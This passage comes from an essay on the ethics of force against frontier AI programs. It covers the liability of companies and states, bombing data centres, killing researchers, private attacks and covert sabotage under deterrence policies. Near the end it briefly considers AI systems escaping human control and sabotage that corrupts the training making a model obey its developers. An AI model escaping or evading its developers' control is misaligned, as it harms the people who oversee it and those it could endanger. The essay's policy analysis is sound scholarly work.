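All three proposals are about stopping programs or states, whereas philosophers usually discuss the liability of individuals. It is not obvious that a group can forfeit a right. A company does not feel pain or fear death, and when people speak of harming it, they usually mean harming its owners, staff or customers.

But companies make decisions that we cannot simply attribute to their members. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss this in *Group Agency* (2011), using a voting puzzle that applies easily to an AI company. Suppose three directors agree that they should cancel a launch if the system is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. They vote as follows.

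| Director | Is the system dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Should we cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company launches the system, although most of its three directors think it is dangerous and most think its safeguards are inadequate. The launch is reckless judged by those two votes. But the first director opposes it, and the other two each have a reason to think launching is safe. If their reasons are good, perhaps none of the directors is culpable, even though the company's decision conflicts with its own findings.

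Arridge would probably hold the company itself liable, as he does oil companies. The company could then lose its chips, money or licence to operate, but the third director's liability would still depend on what he did and knew.

A state can be at fault for a private company's conduct without having controlled it. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a company's acts count as the state's only in certain cases, such as when the state directed them. But the state may have its own duty to prevent the harm. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941 and ruled that the smelter must stop causing such damage.

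Article I of the draft agreement would require each member to prevent anyone in its territory from developing superintelligence. A member that left a dangerous company alone would break its own promise, even if no official had helped the company. A state outside the agreement would have made no such promise, but the Trail decision suggests it could still have a duty not to let a company endanger neighbouring states.

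This makes the state answerable for its failure, but the harm still falls on individual people. If sanctions cost a country of 50 million people $1 billion, each person loses $20 on average. On Tadros's view, citizens might have a duty to bear a loss of that size to protect people abroad, even if they had voted for stricter regulation. It is much less plausible that any of them has a duty to die because a minister hired too few inspectors.

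States can also consent to measures against themselves. A government that signed the draft agreement would agree in advance that other members could stop a forbidden program on its territory, so it would have little ground for complaint if they disabled a laboratory it owned. But neither a government nor an employer can consent, on a laboratory technician's behalf, to the technician being killed.

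### Destroying computers and killing researchers

Unlike a death, the loss of equipment can be divided among many people. Suppose a state destroys an empty $2 billion data centre owned by a company with four million shareholders. Each loses $500 on average. Some will be pensioners who knew nothing about the danger, but people who buy shares accept that they may lose what they invested. If the AI system turns out to have been harmless, the state can pay for a new building.

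A strike on a data centre may harm its customers more than its owners. If a hospital stores its records there, the strike could harm patients, who never accepted that risk. A government therefore has to find out what else the computers do before it treats their destruction as a merely financial loss.

Destroying equipment may also do little good if the staff can start again elsewhere. The proposed agreement estimates that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. It cites this number because a small group would be easier for inspectors to check for forbidden research, and it proposes doing so through interviews and whistleblower programs. A more ruthless government might conclude that killing researchers would delay a program longer than destroying its chips. Israel killed several nuclear scientists in its June 2025 attack on Iran.

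If a government kills a researcher asleep at home because of what she knows, it is acting on a prediction that she would choose to use that knowledge and that her work would then contribute to a disaster. If she is replaceable, her death may not even delay the program. So the case for killing her is usually weaker than the case for killing someone who is about to release a dangerous system, even if both are equally responsible for designing it.

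### Who may act

A stranger may stop a murderer who is about to stab somebody if the police are far away, but this does not imply that private people may attack an AI company whenever its directors are liable to defensive harm. The attacker might be mistaken about the danger, kill a cleaner or start a conflict that harms millions of people.

Robert Nozick proposed a principle while discussing private punishment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. If an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition held, a person may not do it without first checking, from the best feasible position, that the condition holds. A man who believes his neighbour stole his car should not lock her in his cellar when a court could examine the evidence. By the same reasoning, an activist who has read alarming articles about a company should not burn down its offices when a regulator could inspect its systems.

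Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, also rejects private violence. In 2023, describing how states might enforce an international ban, he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In a 2026 essay he argues that only law can enforce such a ban.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is plausible even to someone who thinks AI directors are liable. A private attack on one company leaves its competitors free to continue, and may win them sympathy, while a law can apply to all of them at once. A law also lets a company avoid force by obeying. An arsonist cannot credibly offer this, since another arsonist may have different demands.

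Governments are better placed to examine evidence, but they do not automatically have authority to act abroad either. The United Nations Charter bans force except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or when the Security Council authorises it. Training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, but the Council can act against a threat to peace without finding that anyone has attacked or is at fault.

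A treaty normally binds only the states that join it, so two governments could not give themselves a legal right to bomb a third by signing one. But a coalition led by the United States and China would include two of the five countries that can veto Security Council action, so it might be able to get the Council's approval, which neither country could get if the other opposed it.

A coalition can have authority without being impartial. The draft agreement would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. Other countries might reasonably suspect that the two would protect their own lead in AI. The two would have a stronger claim to authority if they accepted the same limits and inspections as other countries, which the draft requires.

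The draft would also require members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against programs outside the agreement. But if members attacked a harmless laboratory in good faith, its staff would keep their rights. An ally who knew the laboratory was harmless would have a strong moral reason to send air defences, which the agreement might forbid.

### Whether sabotage would work

No one can be liable to sabotage as defensive force if it fails to reduce the danger. MAIM and similar policies require governments to know when a foreign program is becoming dangerous. CNAS warns that AGI may not emerge at a single, observable moment, and recommends better ways to track what goes into AI systems and how well they perform. In the exercise RAND describes, participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether China would gain a lasting advantage from its AGI.

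Counting chips helps only as long as dangerous systems need many of them. The proposal for the agreement cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> in five years, below the threshold at which the agreement requires permission. The proposal would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though it acknowledges that a breakthrough could come with little warning.

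*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that states could use their ability to sabotage each other as leverage to demand more openness. For example, an AI system might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with an agreement. That would protect most of the rival's secrets, though both sides would have to trust the inspecting system. The paper calls for more technical work on such methods.

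Using sabotage as leverage raises a moral problem, because refusing inspection does not by itself make anyone liable to be killed. A state could more easily justify threatening to disable the program's computers than threatening to kill people.

Another objection is that sabotage could start a war. Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", which does not rule it out. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states make clear which responses they would use at each stage, beginning with espionage and covert sabotage before anything like an airstrike. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

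Clear stages would help if both sides could recognise what was happening, but covert sabotage is designed to look like an accident. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. A company whose run crashed because of faulty software might blame a foreign government, which could then face retaliation for something it had not done. Placing data centres in remote areas would reduce civilian deaths from strikes, but governments might be more willing to order strikes as a result.

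Covert sabotage could increase the danger it was meant to prevent. Suppose saboteurs corrupt a company's training data to make its model less capable. They might instead damage the training that makes the model obey its developers. If the company released the model without noticing, the saboteurs would be partly responsible for any harm that followed. Switching off the computers is safer in this respect than corrupting the training data, although the company is more likely to notice.

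Dismantling existing AI chips and the factories that make them would reduce the need for force, because starting again might take a decade or more. The agreement's drafters prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and to rely on monitoring instead. They acknowledge that a state could then break the rules and build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to respond. The compromise is reasonable, but governments may have weeks rather than years to decide whether to use force.

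*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes resilience instead. A country that could withstand whatever a rival did with AGI would have less reason to attack first. For example, if it could protect its power grid and keep its nuclear deterrent, bombing the rival's laboratory might no longer be necessary, in which case the people inside would not be liable to be killed, however aggressive their government was.

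Resilience is a less convincing answer to a system that escapes human control. The agreement's drafters argue that some AI-enabled weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. They also doubt that defences would be ready before the first dangerous systems. If they are right, protecting the power grid would not make force unnecessary. Even then, a government would still need evidence that the program it wanted to attack could produce such a system.
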